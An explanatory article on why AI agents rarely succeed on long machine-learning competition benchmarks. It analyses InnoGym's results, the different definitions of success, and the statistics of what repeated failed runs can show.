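# Near-zero solve rates on long machine-learning competition benchmarks, and what explains them

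## Competitions as tests for AI agents, and what counts as success

In a machine-learning competition, teams write programs to solve the same problem, usually a prediction problem, and a fixed formula ranks their results. Competitions often run for weeks or months. Researchers have turned many old ones into benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by themselves, repeatedly writing and running code. Agents rarely or never succeed on some of these benchmarks.

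Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) published the clearest case, *InnoGym*, in December. They gave three agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-v3.1, ten tasks and three attempts at each. No attempt at two of the tasks produced an entry that the grader could score, and no agent beat the best human result on any of the ten. Yet a month later Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* that their agent ML-Master 2.0 had reached medal standard on 56.44% of the tasks in MLE-bench, another collection of old competitions. The two studies used different tasks, agents and time limits, and they also defined success differently.

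### How a competition works

Kaggle, the platform behind many of these benchmarks, opened in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. Its entrants compete for medals, recognition and prize money by trying to find the best solution to a problem, judged by a stated metric, within a limited time (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a machine-learning competition usually works. The organiser publishes a training set of examples with the right answers and a test set of further examples without them. Entrants fit a model to the training set and use it to predict the missing answers. A valid submission is a list of predictions, one for each item in the test set. The organiser scores each submission with a metric, such as the share of correct predictions, and ranks the teams on a leaderboard by their best score.

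A team that submits often enough can tune its entry to the quirks of the test set. Organisers therefore split the hidden answers into two parts, as *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) explains. They use one part to score a public leaderboard during the contest and keep the other secret until the end, when it determines the private leaderboard and the winners.

Some contests have no test set. For example, if the task is to pack circles with the largest possible sum of radii, the organiser checks that no circles overlap and then adds up the radii.

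### Why benchmark makers use old competitions

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition by an objective scoring function, a fixed period, and many independent teams working in parallel. A benchmark built from past competitions keeps these features, so it needs no human judge and can compare agents with the hundreds or thousands of people on the original leaderboard. The problems are also rarely trivial, since someone thought them worth a contest. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 Kaggle competitions chosen from a list of 5,673, and those 75 offered $1,948,016 in prizes.

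Reusing competitions, however, carries a risk of leakage. Sculley and colleagues, most of them at Kaggle, consider a test leaked once it appears online, and they found that every major language model they tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets in detail. Such leaks should raise scores, so they are a poor explanation for rates near zero. They may also have had little effect in 2024. When Chan and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions to hide which competition each came from, an agent running on GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original wording.

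The comparison with people is also only approximate. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret even after a contest closes. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They also wrote their own grading code for every task. Agents can also use methods that did not exist when the human entrants competed. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with the human baselines are "not apples-to-apples".

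### What an agent does in a run

An agent consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to search for solutions. A run is one complete, independent attempt at a task, and the time budget is the clock time allowed for each run. Chan and colleagues allowed 24 hours per run on a machine with one graphics processor, and normally made three runs per competition.

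A run begins with written instructions. In *TraceML* (2026), a study of agents on Kaggle tasks, these give the location of the data, a sample submission that fixes the required columns and number of rows, a working folder, and a grading command. The agent's goal is to get the highest score it can before time runs out. It typically starts by listing the files and looking at a few rows of data, then writes a complete program, or pipeline, that loads the data, trains a model and writes out predictions.

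What follows is a loop. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, describe it for AIDE, a widely used scaffold built for this kind of task:

1. The backbone drafts a few complete programs.
2. The scaffold runs each program and collects its output: training logs, any error message, and a validation score. The program computes this score on a part of the training data that it did not train on.
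3. If a program crashed, the backbone rewrites it. If it worked, the backbone makes one change that might improve it.
4. When the budget runs out, the scaffold submits the program with the best validation score, and the grader marks its predictions on the hidden test set.

Crashes are common in this loop. Ko and colleagues examined 1,700 programs from AIDE runs, split evenly among drafting, repair and improvement. Of these, 1,094 crashed, 81 timed out or stopped early, and 525 ran cleanly. A run can still succeed after many crashes if it produces one good program.

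The validation score in step 2 is the agent's own estimate, so poorly chosen validation data can lead the agent to submit the wrong program. Benchmarks differ in how much feedback they give. Agents in *TraceML* could use the grading command as often as they liked. Chan and colleagues supplied a checker that accepted a file or returned an error message but gave no score. The same Kaggle task can therefore be harder in one benchmark than in another.

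### Three meanings of "long"

Writers on agents call a task long, or "long-horizon", for at least three different reasons, and the three need not go together.

**Human working time** is the time people need to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, measures task length this way. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

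It is hard to say how much human time a competition requires. Zhang and colleagues put the human effort behind their source tasks at one week to one year, and Kaggle entrants often have weeks or months, but a deadline only shows how long teams could work, not how long the problem requires. Chan and colleagues estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of their 75 competitions and would need more than ten hours for 15. A sensible solution is still far from a winning one. METR's measure doesn't settle the question either, because METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

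**Agent clock time** is the time that passes while the agent works. Zhu and colleagues are referring to clock time when they describe "ultra-long-horizon" work lasting tens of hours. The agent may spend much of this time waiting, because training a large model can take hours during which the backbone does nothing.

**The number of steps or tokens** (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) measures how much the agent does. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. The count in a log can be much higher than the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. One agent in that study took 98 actions in 22 minutes and spent most of them waiting for a reply to a message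 it had sent to the wrong colleague.

Two benchmarks show that a longer run can use fewer tokens. In 2024 Chan and colleagues gave an agent running o1-preview up to 24 hours per Kaggle competition, and it used about 1.9 million tokens on each. Runs by 17 newer models on the command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) were far shorter, averaging 88.9 minutes, but used 9.8 million tokens on average, about five times as many.

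A "long-horizon" benchmark may have tasks that require a lot of human effort, a lot of computing time, or many steps, and the likely explanation for a low score depends on which. If a task would take people a lot of effort, the agent may lack the skill. If it needs a lot of computing time, a 12-hour budget may be too short to train the models that the winners trained, however skilled the agent is. If it takes many steps, early mistakes and forgotten details can do more damage.

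### The ladder of success

The definition of "success" varies just as much. A pass mark is the score a run must reach to count as a success, and the solve rate is the share of runs, or of tasks, that reach it. Competition benchmarks offer many possible pass marks, from low to high.

In a hypothetical contest, entrants sort photographs of leaves by plant disease, and the metric is the share they sort correctly. A program that always names the most common disease scores 40%. Of 1,000 human teams, the median team scored 81%, the 100th-placed team 90% and the winner 94%. An AI agent then attempts the contest in 20 separate runs.

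| Pass mark | Score needed | Runs that reach it | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | any | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Simple baseline | above 40% | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Median entrant | above 81% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Bronze medal | at least 90% | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Best human result | above 94% | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Both "the agent succeeds nine times in ten" and "the agent never succeeds" are true of these 20 runs.

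The lowest level of success is a valid submission, which depends only on form. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) defines a submission as valid if the grader can read and score it without errors, and the submission success rate is the share of runs that produce one. Zhang and colleagues write the score of a solution as *V* = *C* × *R*, where *C* is 1 for a valid solution and 0 for any other, and *R* measures quality. An excellent model therefore scores zero if its predictions are in a badly formatted file. The two InnoGym tasks without a valid submission differ from a missed medal because they provide no evidence of how good the agents' models were.

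The cutoff for a medal depends on how many teams entered the competition. Under Kaggle's rules, which Chan and colleagues adopted, bronze goes to the top 10% of teams when 1,000 or more entered, and to the top 40% when fewer than 250 did.

Real results, like the invented ones, depend on what counts as success. In the 2024 tests by Chan and colleagues, the best agent, o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, produced a valid submission in 82.8% of runs, beat the median entrant in 29.4% and won a medal of any colour in 16.9%. The choice of criterion can even reverse a ranking. GPT-4o in MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold, made valid submissions in 44.3% of runs and won medals in 0.8%, while Llama 3.1 405B in AIDE made valid submissions in only 27.3% but won medals in 3.0%. This reversal is tentative because the medal figures rest on few successes.

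The success rate also depends on how runs are counted. *Praxist* (2026) includes runs that never receive a score in the total and counts them as no medal. In the leaf contest, this gives 3 medals in 20 runs, or 15%; leaving out the two invalid runs would give 3 in 18, or about 17%. Counting tasks instead of runs can make a larger difference. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won at least one medal in three runs on 54 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, or 72%. A task counts even if two of its three runs failed, so the share of single runs that win a medal can be no higher and is usually lower. By the same logic, a zero-success task, on which no recorded run succeeded, is a stricter finding than a low average. It still means little unless the author states which rung the runs failed to reach and how many runs there were.

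Graded scores avoid the cliff at the pass mark by giving credit for partial results. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) makes the case for them: a failed attempt at a long task may still contain finished sub-tasks, and a pass-or-fail mark hides the difference between an agent that nearly finished and one that barely started. For competitions a natural choice is the percentile rank, which *AIRA_2* (2026) uses as its main measure. With *N* entries on the leaderboard and the agent in place *R*, it is

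*P* = (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1) × 100,

so that the winner gets 100 and the last entrant 0. In the leaf contest, an agent in 101st place out of 1,000 misses the bronze medal by one place and adds nothing to the medal rate. Its percentile rank is 90.0.

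## The InnoGym results: two tasks with no valid submission

InnoGym, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, tests whether an agent can innovate, either by beating the best known solution to a problem or by matching it with a new method. Its top pass mark is stricter than a Kaggle medal because a run must set a new record to reach it.

### From 197 candidate tasks to ten

Zhang and colleagues started from 197 tasks. Most came from contests held between 2018 and 2024. These were competitions at NeurIPS (a large machine-learning conference), the KDD Cup (a yearly data-mining contest), the ROADEF challenge (a contest on industrial planning problems), and China's graduate contest in mathematical modelling. They added some classic hard problems from science and engineering.

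In a first round, InnoGym kept a task only if its data, a scoring program, a leaderboard and at least one reference solution were available, and if it didn't need too much computing power. It also split contests with separable parts into several tasks. This left 72 tasks. In a second round, it dropped tasks whose scoring programs could not be repaired, then chose 18 of the rest for a balance of fields, preferring newer and more representative tasks. Many of the 54 tasks cut in this round may therefore have been usable.

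All 18 are "improvable" tasks, meaning that people have found valid solutions but none known to be the best possible. InnoGym excludes problems with a known optimum and problems that nobody has solved.

The main experiment covers only ten of the 18 tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe these ten as easier to run, with smaller computing needs and fewer software dependencies. Nine are machine-learning competitions and the tenth is circle packing. The eight they left out include all three ROADEF problems. The two tasks without a valid submission are therefore among those that were easier to run, though not necessarily easier to solve.

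### How InnoGym checks and scores a submission

Each task has a validator, a short conventional program that accepts or rejects a submission. For tasks that require an answer file, the validator checks the file type, the column names, and whether each entry is present and within the allowed values. For tasks that require code, it looks for a function with the prescribed inputs and outputs and runs it on a small test input. It rejects the submission if the function is missing, crashes or returns the wrong type of result. Agents have access to the validator, so in principle they can find and fix formatting errors. They have no access to the scoring program, the hidden test data or the reference solutions.

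Besides the score *V* = *C* × *R* (validity times quality), InnoGym uses two measures that compare it with *B*, the best known human score:

- gain: *G* = *V* − *B*
- ratio: *G* / *B*

A positive gain means a new record. The ratio equals *V* / *B* − 1, so it is 0 when the agent matches the best human result and −1 when it scores nothing. On a sleep-stage classification task, for example, the best known score is 69.23 and the MLAB agent reached 54.59. Its gain is −14.64 and its ratio is −0.21, so it got 79% of the best score.

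InnoGym also rates novelty from 0 to 100. One AI system summarises each solution's method, and another compares the summary with those of known solutions. An invalid submission gets zero for novelty too.

### Three scaffolds and one backbone

The three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v3.1, with the same sampling settings, but they worked differently. MLAB plans in ordinary language, then takes high-level actions such as editing a file, running a training script or reading a log. CodeAct writes every action as a short Python program, which can call software libraries or run system commands. AIDE follows the loop described earlier, branching from its more promising programs.

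Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 90 runs. A run ended when the agent completed a submission or after 12 hours, whichever came first.

### Which runs were valid

Zhang and colleagues report submission success rates as percentages of three runs. The table converts them to counts.

| Task | MLAB | CodeAct | AIDE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEETL: imagined movements, from brain signals | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 9 |
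| BEETL: stages of sleep, from brain signals | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| BELKA: which molecules bind to a protein | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Circle packing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Cross-Domain Meta-Learning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Next-product recommendation | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| OAG: data on academic papers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
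| Perception Test Temporal Action Localisation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RCIC: treatments of cells, from microscope images | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| Trojan detection: hidden triggers in a language model | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| **All tasks** | **17 of 30** | **12 of 30** | **12 of 30** | **41 of 90** |

Of the 90 runs, 41 ended in a valid submission. The two tasks with no valid submission are Cross-Domain Meta-Learning, in which a program must learn new image categories from a few examples each, and Temporal Action Localisation, in which it must find when each action in a video begins and ends.

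Whether a run was valid depended much more on the pairing of task and scaffold than on luck from one run to the next. Of the 30 pairings, 11 had three valid runs, 12 had none, and seven had mixed results. If every run had had the same 46% chance of being valid, about eight pairings would have been expected to come out all valid or all invalid, but 23 did.

The task on imagined movements shows how much the scaffold can matter. CodeAct and AIDE failed in all six runs, while MLAB succeeded in all three with the same backbone and time limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CodeAct and AIDE are probably weaker at handling complicated file structures and tools. That fits this task, but no scaffold was better on every task. On the cell images, only MLAB never made a valid submission.

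The number of tasks with no valid submission also depends on how many scaffolds the researchers tried. MLAB alone would have left three such tasks, CodeAct alone four, and AIDE alone five, but only two had no valid submission from any of the three scaffolds. A fourth scaffold might have lowered the number further, and three runs for each agent is a small sample.

### How far the valid submissions fell short

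InnoGym reports each result as a gain relative to the best known score. The scores below are the best known score plus that gain, using each agent's best valid run. Scales differ between tasks. A dash means that no run was valid.

| Task | Best known | Lowest known | MLAB | CodeAct | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEETL: imagined movements | 76.33 | 31.47 | 40.67 | – | – |
| BEETL: stages of sleep | 69.23 | 27.91 | 54.59 | – | 15.61 |
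| BELKA | 30.62 | 1.26 | 11.60 | 2.48 | 0.61 |
| Circle packing | 2.635 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 2.627 | 2.39 |
| Cross-Domain Meta-Learning | 69.90 | 26.50 | – | – | – |
| Next-product recommendation | 41.21 | 29.53 | 24.11 | 0.05 | – |
| OAG | 83.45 | 49.95 | 54.86 | 53.07 | 53.58 |
| Temporal Action Localisation | 48.59 | 14.50 | – | – | – |
| RCIC | 99.76 | 49.15 | – | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Trojan detection | 57.70 | 6.70 | 2.90 | 7.60 | – |

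CodeAct's result on circle packing came closest to a record, falling 0.3% short. If passing means beating the best human, the solve rate is zero on all ten tasks.

Of the 18 pairings with a score, 11 beat a much lower pass mark, the lowest known score on the leaderboard. Some did respectably, such as MLAB on sleep stages, whose result lies about two thirds of the way from the lowest known score to the best. Others barely passed, such as CodeAct on Trojan detection, which scored 7.60 against the lowest entry's 6.70. The remaining seven pairings produced valid submissions but scored below every known human entry.

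The academic-papers task is a better measure of the agents' skill than the two tasks with no valid submission. Eight of its nine runs produced valid submissions, so formatting was not the main obstacle. All three agents scored within two points of one another, just above the lowest human score and nearly 30 points below the highest. The backbone model or the time limit could explain that gap.

Ratios are a poor guide to how agents place against human entries, because human scores are much more tightly bunched on some tasks than on others. MLAB fell below the lowest known human entry on product recommendation with a ratio of −0.42, while CodeAct beat the lowest entry on Trojan detection with a lower ratio, −0.87.

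### A valid submission no better than chance

The cell-image task, RCIC, shows that a valid submission can mean little. Recursion (2019), a drug-discovery company, ran the contest on Kaggle for several months, and more than 860 teams entered. *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes the data, which consist of 125,510 microscope images of human cells, most of them treated with a short piece of RNA that reduces the activity of a particular gene. A program has to identify the treatment from an image.

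CodeAct and AIDE each made one valid submission to this task, and both scored 0.09, against a best known score of 99.76. The score is the percentage of images labelled correctly, and guessing at random among the 1,108 treatments would also score 0.09% on average. Including the 30 control treatments and the untreated cells brings the number of classes to 1,139, and chance is still 0.09%.

An even simpler program that named the same treatment for every image would also have scored about 0.09%, because each of the 1,108 treatments appears once in every experiment. InnoGym deliberately accepts files that repeat a single label. Zhang and colleagues tested their scoring programs with such files and confirmed that they received valid but low scores.

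The task is hard, but ordinary methods do far better than chance on it. The main difficulty is that cells photographed in different weeks look different for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and the test images come from experiments the program has never seen. A standard image-recognition network trained by Sypetkowski and colleagues labelled 75.1% of such images correctly, and adjusting the network's internal statistics to each batch of images raised this to 87.1%. The researchers used eight A100 graphics processors, and an agent with less hardware might have needed a smaller model or fewer images.

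The leading human entries took even more work. *Recursion Cellular Image Classification*, by the competitor ngxbac, describes a winning solution that trained a model in three stages, first on the control images, then on the 1,108 treatments, and finally on additional images the model had labelled itself.

A score exactly at chance suggests that the agents' programs either learned nothing or lost what they learned, for instance by attaching predictions to the wrong images. It is impossible to tell which without the logs. In practice, the two valid submissions were no more useful than an invalid one. If the pass mark were "better than chance" instead of "valid", RCIC would be a third task on which every run failed.

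The novelty scores have the same weakness. CodeAct's chance-level submission received 83.33 for novelty, the highest of any agent on any task. Zhang and colleagues warn that novelty matters only when performance is also good, and they conclude that agents have enough new ideas but cannot turn them into correct, robust programs. Their claim about correctness and robustness is better supported than their claim about ideas, because a method can look unlike every known solution simply because it is wrong.

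InnoGym also tested asking AIDE for more innovative solutions on three tasks. AIDE's scores fell slightly on all three, by 0.94 points on sleep stages, 1.89 on academic papers and 0.12 on circle packing.

### How the averages treat failures

The headline averages understate the agents' failures because they leave out tasks where an agent had no valid run. For each remaining task, Zhang and colleagues take the agent's best score from its valid runs, then average these scores. MLAB's average ratio of −0.45, which corresponds to a little over half of the best human score, covers only seven of the ten tasks. CodeAct's average covers six tasks and AIDE's five, so the agents are not compared on the same set.

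In an appendix, InnoGym repeats the calculation with a ratio of −1 for every task on which an agent had no valid run. The paper calls this treatment pessimistic, but it follows from the paper's own formula, because an invalid submission has *C* = 0 and therefore a score of 0 and a ratio of −1.

| Scaffold | Tasks with a valid run | Average ratio on those tasks | Average ratio on all ten, failures as −1 |
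|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| CodeAct | 6 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| AIDE | 5 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

AIDE is ahead of CodeAct on the first measure and 0.01 behind on the second. The second comparison is fairer, but a difference that small is not meaningful here.

MLAB's lead is larger, about 0.20 over each of the others. To see how much such differences depend on the choice of tasks, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten tasks with replacement and recalculated the averages. The 95% interval for MLAB's average is −0.82 to −0.42. Its lead over AIDE looks fairly well supported (p = 0.007), and its lead over CodeAct less so (p = 0.035). MLAB, running on GPT-4o, had rarely won a medal on MLE-bench in 2024, so a scaffold's ranking on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

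Even −0.62 overstates MLAB's performance, because it uses only the best of three runs on each task. On product recommendation, for example, MLAB scored 24.11 in one run and failed in the other two, so its average is about 8 if failures count as zero. Its exact average ratio over all 30 runs can't be calculated without the score of every valid run, but it is at most −0.66, the value if every valid run had matched MLAB's best on that task.

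### Are the tasks "future-oriented"?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two tasks without a valid submission, and the low scores elsewhere, show that the benchmark is "distinctly future-oriented". They think these are long-horizon problems that the next generation of agents will have to master, since they require continuous iteration and tens of hours of running time.

The experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. If the tasks need tens of hours, a 12-hour limit ruled out a competitive result, whatever the agent's ability. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI research tasks, gives some reason to think the limit was tight. Agents running on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 took more than 11 hours to reach their best scores there.

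A shortage of time explains poor scores better than it explains missing submissions. A valid answer file can contain the same guess on every line, and valid code only has to run on a small test input and return the right type of result. Neither should take 12 hours. An agent could still have run out of time if it spent its whole budget on a training job that never finished, or if it kept working on a better solution without first saving a simple one. Those would be planning failures, which a longer limit might not fix.

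In the paper's main text, Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the two failures to "intricate data formats or complex requirements". This explanation is more plausible for a submission that never passed the validator, but it has little to do with a long horizon, because an agent can misread a file format in its first minute.

The known human solutions provide another clue, though a weak one. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the solutions to each task differ in method, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two failed tasks have the lowest values, 25.00 for action localisation and 36.80 for meta-learning, while the other eight tasks in the experiment lie between 54.52 and 71.67. Perhaps every entrant to these two tasks has to use much the same design, with less room to improvise. The pattern may also be an accident, since one task has only two known solutions and the other has three. Those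 solutions did run in InnoGym's own environment with scores close to the published ones, so the tasks are not simply broken.

The experiment also does not show that the two tasks were beyond the language models of 2025, because all 18 runs at them used DeepSeek-v3.1. Zhang and colleagues compared backbones only on circle packing, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.49, GPT-5 2.44 and DeepSeek-v3.1 2.40. They conclude that performance depends heavily on the strength of the backbone. Yet with DeepSeek-v3.1 fixed, the best score on the same problem varied much more, from 2.21 to 2.63, depending on the scaffold. The comparison also does not test whether a stronger backbone would handle a difficult file format, since all nine circle-packing runs in the main experiment were valid.

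Circle packing was also the only task on which InnoGym varied the running time. Scores kept rising as runs went on, but by smaller amounts. In another test, AIDE was given a solution that scored 2.59 and found better ones, although its best score from scratch in the main experiment was 2.39. A good starting point may matter just as much on the two tasks with no valid submission. Both competitions also appear in another benchmark, MLRC-Bench, where agents begin with working code.

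The run logs for the two tasks would show whether the agents crashed while loading the data, ran out of time or memory, submitted a file that the validator rejected, or never submitted anything. The paper does not analyze these logs, and its first page lists the code repository as "Coming soon".

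## What a few failed runs can prove

On each of two InnoGym tasks, all nine runs ended without a valid submission. An agent that can never complete these tasks would produce that result, but so could one that sometimes completes them and was unlucky. We can use probability theory to calculate an upper limit on the true success rate.

### The upper limit after *n* failures

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with the same probability *p* in every run, and no run affects another. It fails a given run with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds half the time will therefore fail three runs in a row one time in eight.

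The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which the observed failures would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With any higher success rate, an unbroken series of *n* failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
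| 299 | just under 1% |

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero, though no number of failures can prove that. But three failed runs are too few to distinguish a task that an agent never completes from one that it completes more often than not.

The 28% limit for nine runs also assumes that someone picked the task before seeing the results. The two InnoGym tasks stand out because their results were zero, which could have happened on any of the ten tasks. If the true rate were 28% on all ten, the chance of nine failures on at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To get a limit that covers all ten tasks at once, we divide the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the limit for each task from 28% to 44%.

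### Three scaffolds, one backbone

The nine runs on each task came from three scaffolds, with three runs each, and each scaffold may have its own success rate. If the runs were independent, nine failures still limit the average of the three rates to at most 28%, but one scaffold's rate could be as high as 63% if the other two never succeed.

InnoGym's task on imagined movements is such a case. The six failures by CodeAct and AIDE would on their own suggest a success rate of at most 39%, but MLAB succeeded every time.

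The runs are also weaker evidence because they share the same backbone model. If DeepSeek-v3.1 misinterprets a task's instructions, it will probably do so in every scaffold, so the later runs will mostly repeat the first one.

Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, considers this most plausible for runs launched in one batch. Such runs share computers and may use settings that make the model write nearly the same text each time. A missing software library, for example, could cause all nine runs to fail.

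Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian about METR's data, where agents attempted many tasks several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, and then runs of the same task will agree, so the agreement doesn't necessarily point to a flaw in the experiments.

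### Mean success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs in three main ways. The mean success rate is the share of single runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For an agent with *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, they differ widely:

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
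| Mean success rate | *p* | 20% | How often does a single run succeed? |
| pass@3 | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 48.8% | Is one success in three tries likely? |
| pass^3 | *p*³ | 0.8% | Can a user rely on the agent every time? |

Pass@k is useful when someone can easily check the results and keep the best, as with InnoGym's validator. Pass^k matters more when every failure does damage, as with payments. If no run solves a task, its observed pass@k is zero.

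The two formulas assume independent runs with the same *p*. On a real benchmark *p* differs between tasks, and the measures can then rank agents in opposite orders. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, ran several models eight times on each of 25 simulated banking tasks in which the agent deals with a bank employee:

| Model | Mean success rate | Tasks with at least one success (pass@8) | Tasks with eight successes (pass^8) |
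|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 of 25 (88%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |

Grok could do more of the tasks, but Sol was more reliable on the ones it could do. If every run by Sol had the same 42.5% chance of success, all eight runs would succeed on only about 0.1% of tasks. In fact, all eight succeeded on 20% of tasks, because Sol's successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

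### What happens when unsolved tasks are run again

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) has much more repetition than InnoGym. It tested an agent running on Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model from Google. Each task was to fix a reported problem in a public Python project, and the agent succeeded if its fix passed hidden tests.

The same agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four runs. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. If every run had had the same chance of success, about 23 tasks would have gone unsolved, far fewer than 83, so the outcome depended mostly on the task.

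Two modified versions of the agent then each attempted the same tasks four times. On the 83 tasks that the original had never solved, they succeeded in 10 of 664 runs. The 10 successes covered seven tasks, and the other 76 remained unsolved after 16 runs each.

Nguyen warns that "never" describes only the runs someone made. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time. Nguyen doesn't credit the modifications with making the seven tasks solvable, because the original agent might also have solved them with more runs.

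The warning is right for any single task, but across all 83 tasks the modified agents succeeded only 10 times, a rate of 1.5%. At a rate of one in ten, they would have succeeded about 66 times. A benchmark with many tasks can therefore show that an agent's success rate on a whole group is near zero, even with few runs per task. InnoGym has only two tasks without a valid submission, and their 18 runs together put an upper limit of only 15% on the average success rate. Nguyen's proportions may also not apply to larger models or to competition tasks.

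### Why long tasks might fail almost every time

By one common argument, even very capable agents should have near-zero solve rates on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability *q*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 500-step task about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

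On this view a near-zero score reveals little about an agent's understanding, and it could rise quickly. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would lift success on the 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*q*).

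For *s* = 50%, this gives about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration. It assumes that *q* is constant, steps are independent, and agents never correct a mistake.

They tested whether *q* stays constant with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. A model received a list of words, each paired with a whole number. Each turn, it was given one word and had to look up the matching number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

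The models became less accurate in later turns, partly because the text they had to read grew longer and partly because it contained their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further the more they inserted. Larger models handled long text better, but the inserted errors still made them less accurate.

Models that reason at length before answering did not have this second problem, so errors on long tasks lead to further errors only in some models. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed no more than six.

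### Half-lives for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to real tasks, measuring length in human working time instead of steps. The data came from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work that a human would need, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

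*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model also predicts that the task length an agent can handle with 80% success is 0.32 times its half-life, the length it can handle with 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across AI models, however, METR found that the 50% length was four to six times the 80% length, whereas the half-life model predicts about three times.

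Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them essential, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Taken literally, the model implies that an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes would complete a task needing 40 hours of human work less than once in a trillion runs. Yet o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of its MLE-bench runs in 2024, on contests that had often lasted weeks. Either a medal requires far less work than the length of a contest suggests, or the chance of failure isn't constant.

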